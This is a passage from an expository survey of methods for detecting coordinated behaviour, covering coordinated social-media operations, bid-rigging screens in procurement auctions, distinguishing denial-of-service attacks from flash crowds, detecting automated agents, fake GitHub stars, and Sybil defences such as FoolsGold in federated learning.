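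Pooling all seven types put between 18 and 23 of the 26 operations in the easy regime, depending on the null model. But every one of these operations was already easy to detect in at least one single type of action. Finding the members became harder. With the daily-rhythm null model, one search method had a median F1 score of 0.64 on the single types where detection was easy, but 0.12 on the pooled data. The F1 score is

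$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

so a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give 0.62.

In *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, an earlier benchmark on the same operations, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues also found their best-matching groups in single types of action. Their joint search kept the types separate instead of adding them up. They suspect that a group visible in one type can break into pieces when the search has to fit the others too.

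### How much of each operation the search found

Detecting that a group exists is easier than finding its members. Iannucci and colleagues identified members by taking the accounts with the largest weights in the spectral test. Their best median F1 score across the operations was 0.62, for reposts of the same post, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 methods in the earlier benchmark.

That comparison makes the spectral method look better than it should, for two reasons. The researchers gave it the number of the operation's accounts active in each dataset, which a real investigator would not know. The 0.62 also comes from the null model that uses only each account's active period, and much of that model's success may come from the longer records for the operations' accounts. Across all single types of action, the median was 0.40 with that null model and 0.24 with the daily-rhythm model.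 The earlier benchmark also used the labels, since it scored each method by whichever of its clusters best matched the operation, and an investigator would not know which cluster that was.

Comparing two other search methods shows how much knowing the group's size helps. One starts with all the accounts and repeatedly removes the account whose removal most raises the average score. It returns the densest group found along the way, meaning the one with the highest total score per account. The other is given the correct size and swaps accounts in and out to make the group denser. The table gives their results on 199 datasets with the daily-rhythm null model. Each dataset contains one operation's accounts and its control accounts, and covers either one type of action or all seven pooled.

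| Predicted regime | Datasets | Significantly dense group (size unknown) | Group matches operation better than chance (size unknown) | Median F1, size unknown | Median F1, size given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51 | 47 | 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hard | 24 | 21 | 8 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Easy | 107 | 105 | 82 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| No measurable signal | 17 | 17 | 7 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

In the easy regime, knowing the group's size more than doubled the median F1 score. An unknown size therefore made the members much harder to find in practice, although it hardly affects the theoretical threshold for detection.

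The regimes are good but imperfect predictors. In 15 of the 51 "impossible" datasets, the search found more of the operation's accounts than expected by chance, whereas luck alone would produce only two or three such results. The excess is probably partly because many pairs shared no items and had no score, which can make a group detectable at a weaker signal than the formulas predict. The regimes also depend on the null model. With the loosest model, 84 per cent of the datasets were easy, compared with 36 per cent with the model based on each item's popularity.

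An analyst with new data cannot tell which regime applies, because estimating the signal requires knowing who the members are. The thresholds are more useful for interpreting a search that finds nothing. If the assumptions held, a spectral test that detected nothing among 10,000 accounts would be evidence against a group of 100 with a signal strength of 2, but little evidence against one with a signal strength of 0.8.

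### Dense groups that were not the operation

The search found a significantly dense group in 190 of the 199 datasets, but that group matched the operation better than chance in only 112. The permutation test for significance shuffled the scores among the pairs 100 times and repeated the whole search each time. It therefore accounted for the search picking the densest group after examining the data, which the investigator in the petrol example failed to account for.

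The test failed for a different reason. Shuffling the scores breaks up every cluster, including clusters of innocent accounts that respond to the same news or keep similar hours. A significant result shows that the high scores are more concentrated than they would be at random, which is true of almost any real social network.

Another group in the data was often denser than the operation. When Iannucci and colleagues applied the spectral method to the pooled data, the accounts it picked typically had an average score between 1.5 and 3.8 times that of the operation's pairs, depending on the null model. But the median precision was between 0.04 and 0.22, so most of these accounts were controls. Some of the controls may have been unlabelled coordinated accounts, like the spammers Seckin and colleagues warned about. The benchmark cannot distinguish them from ordinary users who reacted to the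 same events.

These results weaken published findings that rest on a cluster's density alone. Many studies divide a coordination network into clusters with algorithms that return clusters even for random networks. Some studies also report high modularity, meaning that the clusters are much more densely connected internally than one would expect by chance, but random networks can have high modularity too. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues used modularity to tune their method, choosing for each type of action the time scale that produced the highest value. This can sharpen accidental groups as well as real ones.

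Investigators can still use clusters to decide where to look. Pacheco and colleagues, for example, traced one to the Backfire Trump app. An analyst can also choose a group using one month's data and test it on the next month's, so that picking the densest group doesn't inflate the result. Shared interests can still affect the result, since fans of the same singer will probably react to the same news in both months.

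## Looking for behaviour that a common shock would not produce

Tests based on residuals need good measurements of costs, because any cost the analyst misses can look like coordination. Some tests avoid this problem by looking for behaviour that would make no sense for a competing firm, whatever its costs. A jump in the price of asphalt may raise every road builder's bid, but it gives none of them a reason to pass up an easy profit.

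Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, ran an early test of this kind that focused on losing bids for state highway contracts. Several members of a ring usually bid on the same contract, one seriously and the others with cover bids. A competing firm hopes to win, so even its losing bids should reflect its costs, while a firm that has agreed to lose can name any figure high enough to lose. Porter and Zona found that costs helped predict how the bids of firms outside the ring ranked, but not how the ring's higher bids ranked. Their method still requires some measure of costs and a list of suspects. It might also have failed in Ticino, where even the rigged bids followed costs.

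### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Competition authorities often treat bid rotation, where firms take turns winning, and repeated wins by the incumbent as warning signs of collusion. Both patterns also have innocent explanations. A firm that has recently won a lot of work may bid high because its crews are busy, which lets other firms win for a while. An incumbent may have lower costs because it knows the job. To distinguish these explanations from collusion, Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion*, compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost.

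For each bid, let $\Delta$ be the firm's own bid minus the lowest rival bid, so that a negative value means the firm won. Let $x$ be the firm's backlog before the auction. The test measures the jump in average backlog at the point where winning turns into losing:

$$\beta = \lim_{\Delta \downarrow 0} E[x \mid \Delta] - \lim_{\Delta \uparrow 0} E[x \mid \Delta]$$

Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. If firms compete, $\beta$ should be zero. If they take turns, narrow losers have larger backlogs than narrow winners, so $\beta$ is positive. The analyst can also set $x$ to 1 for incumbents and 0 for other firms. If a cartel protects incumbents, $\beta$ is then negative.

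A busy firm will lose more often than an idle one even under competition, but it should not lose more of its close races. Let $D(b)$ be the probability that a firm wins if it bids $b$. When the lowest rival bid is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its own, its probability of winning is

$$\frac{D(b) - D(b+\varepsilon)}{D(b-\varepsilon) - D(b+\varepsilon)}$$

Suppose an idle firm has a 30 per cent chance of winning at its chosen bid, 31 per cent if it bids slightly less and 29 per cent if it bids slightly more. The ratio is 0.01/0.02, or one half. For a busy firm with chances of 10, 10.5 and 9.5 per cent, the ratio is 0.005/0.01, which is also one half.

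This works only if the probability of winning changes smoothly with the bid. Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent can do a job for 90 and its only rival for 100. The incumbent can bid just under 100 and the rival 100, so the incumbent wins narrowly every time without any agreement. Kawai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that it costs something to prepare a bid, since a rival that is sure to lose would then stay away. If preparing a bid costs $k$, then in a simple version of their model a competing firm wins a close race with probability at least

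$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\right)$$

because a firm that usually lost such races would do better by bidding slightly less. If preparing a bid costs 2 per cent of the contract's value and "close" means within 0.2 per cent, the minimum is 45 per cent. In a close race between two firms, neither can then have more than a 55 per cent chance.

Kawai and colleagues also assume that firms know their own costs and learn the results of past auctions. Winning one contract may change a firm's later costs, but a tiny change in a rival's bid must not sharply change what a losing firm can expect to earn in future. Threatening a price war against anyone who undercuts the agreed winner would violate this condition. The analyst needs only a rough measure of backlog and does not have to observe costs.

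Kawai and colleagues tried the test on contracts to supply milk to schools in Ohio. In 1993, executives of two dairies confessed to rigging bids on the basis of incumbency, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Case Study* (2015). The researchers compared auctions with only accused dairies to auctions with none, leaving out two years in which the cartel had broken down. In an average year, incumbents won 86 per cent of the auctions they entered in the first group and 81 per cent in the second. That difference is too small to be strong evidence of collusion, but the two groups differed more in close races.

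The second dataset covers 11,207 construction auctions held by 16 municipalities in the Tohoku region of Japan between 2004 and 2018. No authority had charged any firm with colluding in these auctions. Since cartels raise prices, Kawai and colleagues expected more collusion among bids that were high relative to the reserve price, the most the city would pay.

| Auctions | Characteristic | Narrow losers minus narrow winners | Standard error |
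|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, accused dairies | Share of incumbents | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Ohio, other dairies | Share of incumbents | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Japan, high bids | Backlog (standard deviations) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Japan, low bids | Backlog (standard deviations) | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Japan, high bids | Share of incumbents | −0.26 | 0.11 |
| Japan, low bids | Share of incumbents | −0.32 | 0.15 |

In Ohio, narrow losers among the accused dairies were 38 percentage points less likely to be incumbents than narrow winners. The result is statistically significant, but it is imprecise because it comes from only 266 bids. This gap differs by 31 points between the accused and the other dairies, with a standard error of about 19, so the difference could be due to chance.

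The Japanese backlog results are much more precise, and they fit the expectation that collusion is concentrated among high bids. The incumbency results do not fit it, because the gap is at least as large among low bids. Incumbents took part in only 4.4 per cent of these auctions, so the incumbency comparison rests on few cases. As a check, Kawai and colleagues compared firms that narrowly came second with firms that narrowly came third, an order that a cartel has little reason to care about. They found no significant gap in backlog or incumbency.

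### Missing bids

The close-bid test needs nearly tied bids, which are strangely rare in some markets. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,000 by the national construction ministry. In the municipal auctions, half of the losing bids exceeded the winning bid by no more than 2 per cent of the reserve price, but few were immediately above it. Chassang and colleagues call this pattern "missing bids".

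Such a gap is suspicious because the winner could have charged more and still won. Suppose a firm bids 100 and has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If it bid 101, its chance would fall only to 24.9 per cent, because rivals rarely bid between 100 and 101. Its expected revenue would rise from 25 to 25.15, and it would do the work slightly less often. The higher bid is therefore more profitable whatever the work costs.

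In general, a competing firm with cost $c$ chooses a bid $b$ that it could not improve by raising it to $b'$:

$$(b - c)\,D(b) \ge (b' - c)\,D(b')$$

Rearranging gives

$$b\,D(b) - b'\,D(b') \ge c\,\bigl(D(b) - D(b')\bigr) \ge 0$$

The last step holds because costs are not negative and a higher bid never wins more often. Therefore, raising the bid must never increase expected revenue. In the example, this means the chance of winning would have to fall to 24.75 per cent or less. This conclusion holds however much a common shock changes $c$.

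A bid can also be suspiciously high. In the city of Tsuchiura, where Chassang and colleagues had other evidence of collusion, firms won 22.6 per cent of the time, but a firm that cut its bid by 2 per cent would have won 66.2 per cent of the time. On these averages, the cut would have raised the expected profit of any firm whose bid was more than about 3 per cent above its cost. Higher costs could justify not cutting a bid, but they would also have given the firm even more reason to raise it, and a rise of 0.08 per cent would have lost almost no contracts.

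Chassang and colleagues combined both conditions to calculate the largest share of bids that could have come from competing firms. Using only the small rise, they found that at most 87 per cent of the bids in Tsuchiura could be competitive. When they added the 2 per cent cut and assumed that firms charge at least 2.5 per cent more than their costs, the maximum fell to 40 per cent.

### What the robust tests guarantee

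The calculation depends on what firms believed about their chances, which nobody recorded. Firms may also have had private information that the analyst lacks. But if they learn from past auctions, their errors should average out, so over many auctions the average chance they expected should be close to the share they would have won. The analyst must choose the auctions using only facts the firm knew before bidding. Choosing only the auctions a firm won, for example, would give a success rate of 100 per cent, which the firm could not have expected.

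Under these conditions, the estimated maximum share of competitive bids is at least as large as the true share in 95 per cent of large samples. If all firms compete, the test therefore wrongly reports some non-competitive bidding at most 5 per cent of the time. Unlike the residual tests, the robust tests allow costs to be correlated in any way, so an unmeasured common shock does not produce false alarms.

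The guarantee covers only firms that compete as Chassang and colleagues define it, each choosing its most profitable bid in the current auction. A firm that consistently misjudges its rivals can fail the test without colluding. The 5 per cent also applies to each test separately. Among the 30 most active firms in each dataset, the test found some non-competitive bidding for 18 in the municipal auctions and 24 in the national ones. If all 60 firms had competed, the expected number of such results would be at most three, but the test does not identify which of the 42 results, if any, are mistakes.

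The guarantee also assumes that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs. Such a change might explain why a firm does not cut its bid or why it does not raise it, but not both. If winning uses up capacity, the true cost of a contract is higher than it looks, which might explain why the firm does not cut its bid but gives it even more reason to raise it. If winning brings useful experience, the true cost is lower. That might explain why the firm does not raise its bid, but it makes cutting more attractive.

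Chassang and colleagues also considered whether random mistakes or rounding could explain the gap above the winning bid. Mistakes would tend to fill the gap, and rounding should leave a similar gap between the second and third bids, but there is none in the data. The Japan Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data for bid rigging. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared for the makers of traffic signs, bridges and floodgates. It remained for the suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

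This caution makes the tests miss a lot. When Chassang and colleagues pooled all the auctions in each dataset, the test based only on raising bids detected very few non-competitive bids, probably because bids from honest auctions had filled the gaps that rigged auctions left in the data.

### How colluders could adapt

A cartel that tries to avoid one of these tests may fail another. To pass the close-bid test while still protecting incumbents, the losers can bid well above the agreed winner, but this creates missing bids. Chassang and colleagues suggest that some gaps may have arisen similarly, because authorities were already flagging tied and nearly tied bids. If the cartel instead fills the gap with close losing bids, the losers could win many more contracts by cutting their prices slightly, and the close-bid test becomes informative again. The cartel could also let non-incumbents win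 some of the close races, but this would make its agreement more complicated.

*Screening Adaptive Cartels*, a companion study that both groups of researchers cite, shows theoretically that using a test cannot help cartels if competing firms almost never fail it. This holds even when cartels know about the test and adapt. Other tests can help a cartel, because its members could threaten to trigger an investigation of anyone who breaks the agreement.

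Still, a careful cartel can escape detection. If every firm submits 1.1 times its competitive bid, as in Bajari and Ye's example, the same firms win the close races as under competition. The bids also match those of competing firms whose costs are 10 per cent higher. No test that allows for unknown costs could detect the collusion from these bids without further information, such as how firms respond when their circumstances change.

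### Shocks that reach only some firms

When a shock reaches only some markets, the others can show what might have happened without it. *Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) uses data from 10,533 auctions held between 2007 and 2016 in 14 cities in Japan's Ibaraki prefecture. Six cities began rejecting bids below a minimum price because they worried that very cheap contractors would do poor work.

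One might expect a minimum price only to raise what a city pays. But cartels often hold their members to the agreed price by threatening a price war, and a minimum price limits how damaging a price war can be. In a simplified version of Chassang and Ortner's model, $n$ firms have the same cost $c$, and the cartel wants the winner to bid $b$. Each of the $n-1$ designated losers could gain about $b - c$ by undercutting the winner. The agreement holds only if

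$$(n-1)(b-c) \le S$$

where $S$ is the future profit that the cartel can take away from members who cheat. With four firms, a cost of 80 and $S = 60$, the highest price the cartel can sustain is 100. A minimum price of 85 guarantees some profit even during a price war. If this reduces $S$ to 45, the highest sustainable price falls to 95.

Competing firms do not depend on such threats. A low minimum price may force up the cheapest bids or lead some firms to bid exactly the minimum, but in Chassang and Ortner's competitive models, the distribution of winning bids above the minimum either stays the same or shifts upwards. A fall in these bids can therefore occur under collusion but is inconsistent with those competitive models.

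Tsuchiura introduced its minimum price in October 2009. Chassang and Ortner compared its winning bids above 80 per cent of the reserve price with those in two nearby cities that did not yet have a minimum price. Tsuchiura's bids fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points relative to the other cities. Across all six cities, the fall was 2.1 points, with a p-value of 0.016. When they included the lower winning bids, the fall was 1.5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

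The cut-off of 80 per cent matters because minimum prices in Tsuchiura ranged from 75 to 85 per cent of the reserve price. If a minimum price forced a competing firm to raise its bid from 78 to 82 per cent, the bid would enter the sample and lower the sample's average. But the results were similar with cut-offs of 78 and 82 per cent, and only 1.2 per cent of winning bids were exactly at the minimum.

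A minimum price might also lower bids by attracting new competitors, and participation did increase in Tsuchiura. Chassang and Ortner argue that new competition should reduce the winning bids of newcomers and established firms alike, whereas weakening a cartel should mainly reduce its members' bids. Across the six cities, winning bids fell by 1.6 points more for the firms that won most often than for the rest, and the fall for the rest was not statistically significant. This supports the cartel explanation but is not quite conclusive, because the frequent winners in Tsuchiura had been charging more to begin with, so new competition might also have lowered their bids more.

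Sellers can also create such shocks themselves. Schurter, whose test checks how bids respond when competition changes, points out that a seller could deliberately vary the reserve price to screen for collusion continuously. The seller would then know that the changes were unrelated to the value of the timber. In markets where algorithms set prices, an auditor can sometimes force one program to change its price and observe how the others react.

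### Recurrent losers in the Philippines

Many public records list who bid and who won, but omit the amounts of the losing bids. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) develops a screen for such records and applies it to 200,065 contracts awarded by district offices of the Philippine public works department between 2017 and 2025. The screen flags pairs of firms in which one wins unusually often when the other also bids, since the regular loser may be submitting cover bids.

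Villamil and Kertész's null model gives every bidder in a tender the same chance of winning. If firms A and B meet in five tenders with four bidders each, B wins all five with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. They calculated this probability for every pair that had met at least three times in the same office during the same three-year congressional term. They then adjusted for the number of tests, aiming to keep false flags to 5 per cent of all flags. The screen flagged 8,728 of 245,368 possible winner–loser relationships. In one office, two firms bid against each other in 171 tenders, and one won 164 while the other won none.

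The 5 per cent figure is much weaker than the guarantee for the robust tests, because flagging a firm counts as correct whenever its chances differ from equal chances. A firm's chances can differ because it has low costs, without any collusion. If such a firm has a 50 per cent chance of winning each tender against three other bidders, it can expect to win 20 of 40. Under the null model, the probability of winning at least 20 is about 1 in 1,700. Longer records make an honest but efficient firm look more suspicious, as happened with small leftover shocks in the residual tests.

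Villamil and Kertész acknowledge this limitation and treat the flags as leads for investigators. They find it especially suspicious when two firms are each flagged as regularly losing to the other, which happened with 29 pairs. The firms in one such pair bid against each other in 145 tenders, and one won 67 while the other won 64. They could have been taking turns, but two strong competitors facing much weaker rivals would produce the same record.

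Official cases provide a partial check on the flags. The department referred three of its offices to the competition authority for suspected bid rigging. In two of them, 57 and 58 per cent of the contested tenders from 2023 to 2025 involved a flagged relationship, which put both among the 12 offices with the highest shares in the country. The third had 27 per cent, close to the average of 26 per cent among other offices with at least one flag. In three offices whose officials faced charges over alleged kickbacks, the shares were only 5 to 15 per cent, though kickbacks do not require rigged bids.

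A low figure does not rule out collusion in an office's tenders, because the screen cannot detect agreements between firms not to bid against each other. Single-bidder contracts were about twice as common in markets without flags (31.9 per cent) as in those with flags (15.1 per cent).

If investigators can obtain the losing bids, they could apply the close-bid test to the flagged pairs. A firm that wins because of lower costs should still win only about half of its close tenders against the regular loser. Investigators would need to run the test on later tenders, because the screen flagged these pairs based on how often one firm had already beaten the other.

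## Separating synchronised attacks from surges of real users

When a news story sends a million people to a small website, the server can fail just as it would under attack. Engineers call such a surge a flash crowd. In a denial-of-service attack, someone floods a site with requests to make it unusable, often from thousands of hijacked computers. *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG* (2026) notes that both use up bandwidth, processing power and memory in similar ways. The operator therefore cannot tell them apart by the load on the server. To serve the crowd and drop the attacker's requests, the operator has to find something that attacking machines do and real visitors do not.

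### Two crowds and two kinds of attack

*Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) is an early comparison of attacks with surges of real users. It used server logs from two such surges. One crowd came to a site where viewers could play along with a television show, and the other followed the results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The attacks were attempts to guess passwords at two sites and visits from the Code Red worm, which spread between web servers in July 2001. Jung and colleagues grouped the visitors' addresses by network, so that computers close to each other on the internet counted together.

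| | Flash crowds | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that had visited before the surge | 42.7% and 82.9% | Code Red: 0 to 14.3% |
| Requests per client | Fewer than usual | Code Red: steady, at 3 or 6 a minute in the largest log. Password guessing: usually 600 to 1,000 a minute from one address |
| Spread over networks | 10% of networks sent 60% and 90% of the requests | Code Red: most networks had only one attacking client |
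| Requested files | Many, with a few very popular | Usually one to three |

The crowds came mostly from large networks because most people are on them, and someone on a large network had often visited the site before. The worm's requests came from whatever machines it had infected. Real visitors also request pages more slowly when a server is overloaded, because they wait longer for each one, while the attacking programs kept to a fixed schedule. Most individual visitors were new in both the crowds and the attacks, so comparing earlier visits separates the two only for whole networks.

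Jung and colleagues suggested that an overloaded server use earlier visits and requests per client to decide which requests to drop. They did not measure how many real visitors this would turn away, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A rule that blocked every new network would have blocked 57 per cent of the networks in the television crowd and 17 per cent in the Chilean one. The share of people blocked would have been lower because the new networks tended to be small, but the rule would have been unfair to users of small networks. Each log also covered less than a day before the surge, and with a longer record fewer networks would have counted as new.

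There is less evidence on attacks. At the four sites where the researchers could check for earlier visits, the worm made only 28 to 192 requests at each, too few to count as a flood. The one large log, with 35,657 requests, contained only the worm's visits, so there was no earlier traffic to compare them with.

Kandula, Katabi and colleagues reported in *Botz-4-Sale* (2005) that attackers were increasingly imitating the browsing of large numbers of ordinary clients, which makes request rates and file choices less informative. Meanwhile, researchers gained much better data on innocent surges. In *Going Viral*, Wendell and Freedman analysed thousands of flash crowds on a single content delivery network, a system of servers that store copies of other people's web pages.

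### Recent detectors and ordinary bursts

One way to recognise an attacker is to estimate how likely a real visitor would be to take the same path through a site, given how popular its pages are. The survey *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* (2025) reports that a method of this kind detected 99 per cent of floods that requested pages at random but only 77.9 per cent of those that resembled real browsing. Both figures are for recall, so they don't measure how many real visitors the method would block.

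*Tanchun* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that uses only flow records, which list how many packets and bytes passed between two addresses but not their content. The detector summarises each visitor's traffic with the server second by second, for 15 seconds at a time, and learns to recognise patterns such as intense or unusually regular access. Its average F1 score was 0.988.

Li and colleagues also trained detectors on ordinary traffic from 1 January 2024 and tested them on traffic from the same place a week later, adding recorded attacks to both. Tanchun's F1 score was 0.98, while four anomaly detectors, which flag whatever differs from normal traffic, scored 0.27 to 0.33. One of them, NetVigil, classified 17 per cent of flows correctly, compared with at least 83 per cent in every other test, probably because it misclassified much of the new week's ordinary traffic as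 attacks.

A flash crowd could change traffic far more than an uneventful week does, but the test data contained no identified flash crowd. Li and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores but no false-positive rate. Tanchun might cope with a real crowd because it judges each visitor separately, and the individual visitors in the 2002 logs made no more requests than usual. Its success a week later is harder to interpret because the ordinary traffic and the attacks in that test came from different networks, so a detector could have scored well partly by learning to tell the networks apart.

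*SweepSketch* (2026) describes a detector for attacks spread over many addresses in one network, and reports how often legitimate bursts caused false alarms. In about eight hours of traffic without attacks, bursts of up to 3,346 packets set off the detector's volume test when the recent average was 102 to 510. The detector raised 1,164 raw alarms, which further checks reduced to 44 alarms in 10 episodes. All 44 came from one of 5,712 blocks of addresses. The false-positive rate is therefore about 0.02 per cent of blocks, but whoever ran that one block would have had more than one false episode an hour. These were everyday bursts on a local network, and a sudden crowd of new visitors might produce more alarms or fewer.

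### Automated visitors with honest purposes

Automated visitors can also be legitimate. Bots make up 30 to 50 per cent of web traffic and malicious bots about 14 per cent, according to estimates cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). Some of the others are now run for AI companies or their users. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes crawlers for AI training, search and assistants from browsing agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on websites.

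Suppose concert tickets go on sale at nine and thousands of people have each told an agent to buy one. The surge is automated and closely synchronised, but every request is made for a real customer. If the agents run in the cloud, their requests come from data centres, so the networks they come from no longer reflect where the customers live. A detector based on the 2002 findings could easily misclassify the requests as an attack.

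Many commercial detectors sort visitors into humans and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's model Claude operated a browser. Three classifiers trained to separate humans from bots classified 30 to 39 per cent of these sessions as human. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their classifiers recognised every agent in the test data and mislabelled no human or bot as one. These classifiers relied mainly on traces of the automation software, which does not produce the stream of small mouse movements that a person's hand does.

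The classifiers could perform worse on a live site. The humans in the data were all solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms, reading pages and doing other tasks, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell the tasks apart. The sessions also included no surges. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify the ticket buyers as agents without showing whether they were part of an attack.

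### Accounts that keep acting together

A news event may bring the same people together once, but accounts under one person's control often act together repeatedly. Facebook used this difference in SynchroTrap, a system that Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe. It records each action as a user, a time and an object, such as the page that the user liked or the internet address that the user logged in from. Actions by users $i$ and $j$ match if they involve the same object and their times $T_i$ and $T_j$ satisfy

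$$|T_i - T_j| \le T_{\text{sim}}$$

where $T_{\text{sim}}$ might be an hour. SynchroTrap adds up the matches over a longer period, such as a week. If the users performed $n_i$ and $n_j$ actions, of which $m$ matched, their similarity is

$$\frac{m}{n_i + n_j - m}$$

Suppose two accounts each like 20 pages in a week. If 15 of these likes match, the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. If their only match is a viral page they both liked within an hour of each other, the similarity is 1/39, or about 0.03, so a single shared reaction to the news produces very little similarity.

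The system then links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. Two accounts can end up in the same cluster through a chain of others even if they aren't similar to each other. To reduce false positives, Facebook kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in such clusters were malicious.

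SynchroTrap gives real users less protection when common shocks recur. Some internet addresses served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day. If many people behind one such address log in when they start work, their logins will match every morning. Cao and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

The table gives the results for August 2013 on Facebook and its photo-sharing service Instagram.

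| Activity | Object that had to match | Campaigns | Accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking a page | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Followed account | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing an app | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Internet address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | Internet address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

The security team measured precision by inspecting random samples of the flagged accounts. The system found about 1.9 million accounts that Facebook's other detectors had missed. But a precision of 99 per cent for page likes implies that about 7,300 of the accounts flagged for page likes were innocent.

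The team inspected only flagged accounts, so the samples do not give a recall or a false-positive rate. Facebook's live data must have included pages that became popular overnight for ordinary reasons, but Cao and colleagues did not separately count how many fans of such pages SynchroTrap flagged. An analyst worried about flash crowds would want that count.

A malicious account could also have an innocent owner. Of the reviewed accounts that had installed rogue apps, attackers had taken over 43 per cent with malware and another 21 per cent by tricking the owners. Facebook gave flagged accounts a CAPTCHA or similar check that a real owner could pass.

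*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar behaviour on GitHub, where programmers publish software and star projects they like. The paper's tool searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project received stars from at least 25 accounts within 30 days. It also flags accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else. It then keeps only projects for which suspected fake stars made up more than half of the stars received in at least one month.

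The tool found 81 per cent of the projects and 76 per cent of the accounts in a known malware campaign. Precision was harder to measure because nobody could check directly whether a star was fake, so the researchers counted deletions instead. About 90 per cent of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57 per cent and 4 per cent.

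This is good evidence that most of the flagged projects were suspicious, but weaker evidence that the accounts were. The evaluation also had no separate set of projects that became popular overnight for legitimate reasons. A project in the news might attract many people who register, give it a star and never return, and they would look like throwaway accounts. He and colleagues say that their evidence alone does not justify removing anyone, and that GitHub would usually need private information, such as IP addresses, to do so.

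In a more recent search, *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed 115,232 of 174,458 AI agents on a shared platform as "puppets", or coordinated inauthentic accounts, because they showed at least one of four warning signs. Manual inspection confirmed 94 per cent of a random sample of 200. However, nearly all the flags came from rapid-fire posting and duplicated text. The synchrony test, which required more than ten agents to post in the same thread within five seconds, flagged only 27 agents. A random sample of 200 would probably include none of them, so the 94 per cent figure is not evidence that the synchrony test works.

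### Honest clients that resemble each other

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model together without sharing their data. Hospitals can use it to keep patient records on their own computers. Each client trains the current model on its own data and sends a server an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model's internal numbers. The server then combines the updates, so someone who registers enough false clients can outweigh the honest ones. Ten similar updates may come from ten hospitals with similar patients or from one person running ten accounts.

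FoolsGold, a defence by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, treats unusual similarity as a sign of false clients. Single updates are noisy, so it adds up all of a client's updates so far into a total $H_i$. It then compares the totals using cosine similarity, the measure that Silva and colleagues used for social media accounts. Each client's initial weight depends on its closest match:

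$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

Before this step, a correction called pardoning protects honest clients that happen to resemble a false one. If client $j$ has a closer match than client $i$, FoolsGold reduces the similarity it counts against $i$. Afterwards, it rescales the weights so that the largest is 1 and pushes high weights towards 1 and low ones towards 0.

Honest clients can still lose their influence. Suppose hospitals A and B treat similar patients and have a similarity of 0.9, while hospital C has a similarity of 0.3 with each of them. Pardoning lowers C's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.9, or 0.1, so C gets an initial weight of 0.9. A and B get 0.1 each, which becomes 0.11 after rescaling and 0 after the last step, so the server ignores both honest hospitals. If all three had a similarity of 0.9, rescaling would restore them all to full weight, so the problem arises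 when some clients are more alike than others.

Fung and colleagues assumed that honest clients' data would differ enough for FoolsGold not to mistake them for colluders. They tested this with five false clients and ten honest ones, whose data ranged from completely separate to fully mixed. The attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time in every version. The false clients therefore had little effect, but the success rate does not measure how much weight each honest client kept. In another test, with a single attacker, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker, and the model became worse at recognising that client's kind of data.

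Other defences assume the opposite and, as *ProDiGy* (2025) points out, treat similar updates as honest and outliers as suspicious. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, compared both kinds of defence on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using real patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals. Defences that discount outliers worked while false clients were a minority, but could fail once half the clients were false.

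FoolsGold did better against false clients that sent identical updates. The model's AUROC was 0.888 even when they made up 60 per cent of participants, compared with 0.889 without an attack. But the honest hospitals' updates also resembled each other, because they reflected the same medical patterns. When the false clients were less alike than the hospitals, FoolsGold penalised the hospitals instead. By the 26th round of training, five false clients had all the weight and every honest hospital had been wrongly excluded. The final AUROC was 0.464, which is worse than chance.

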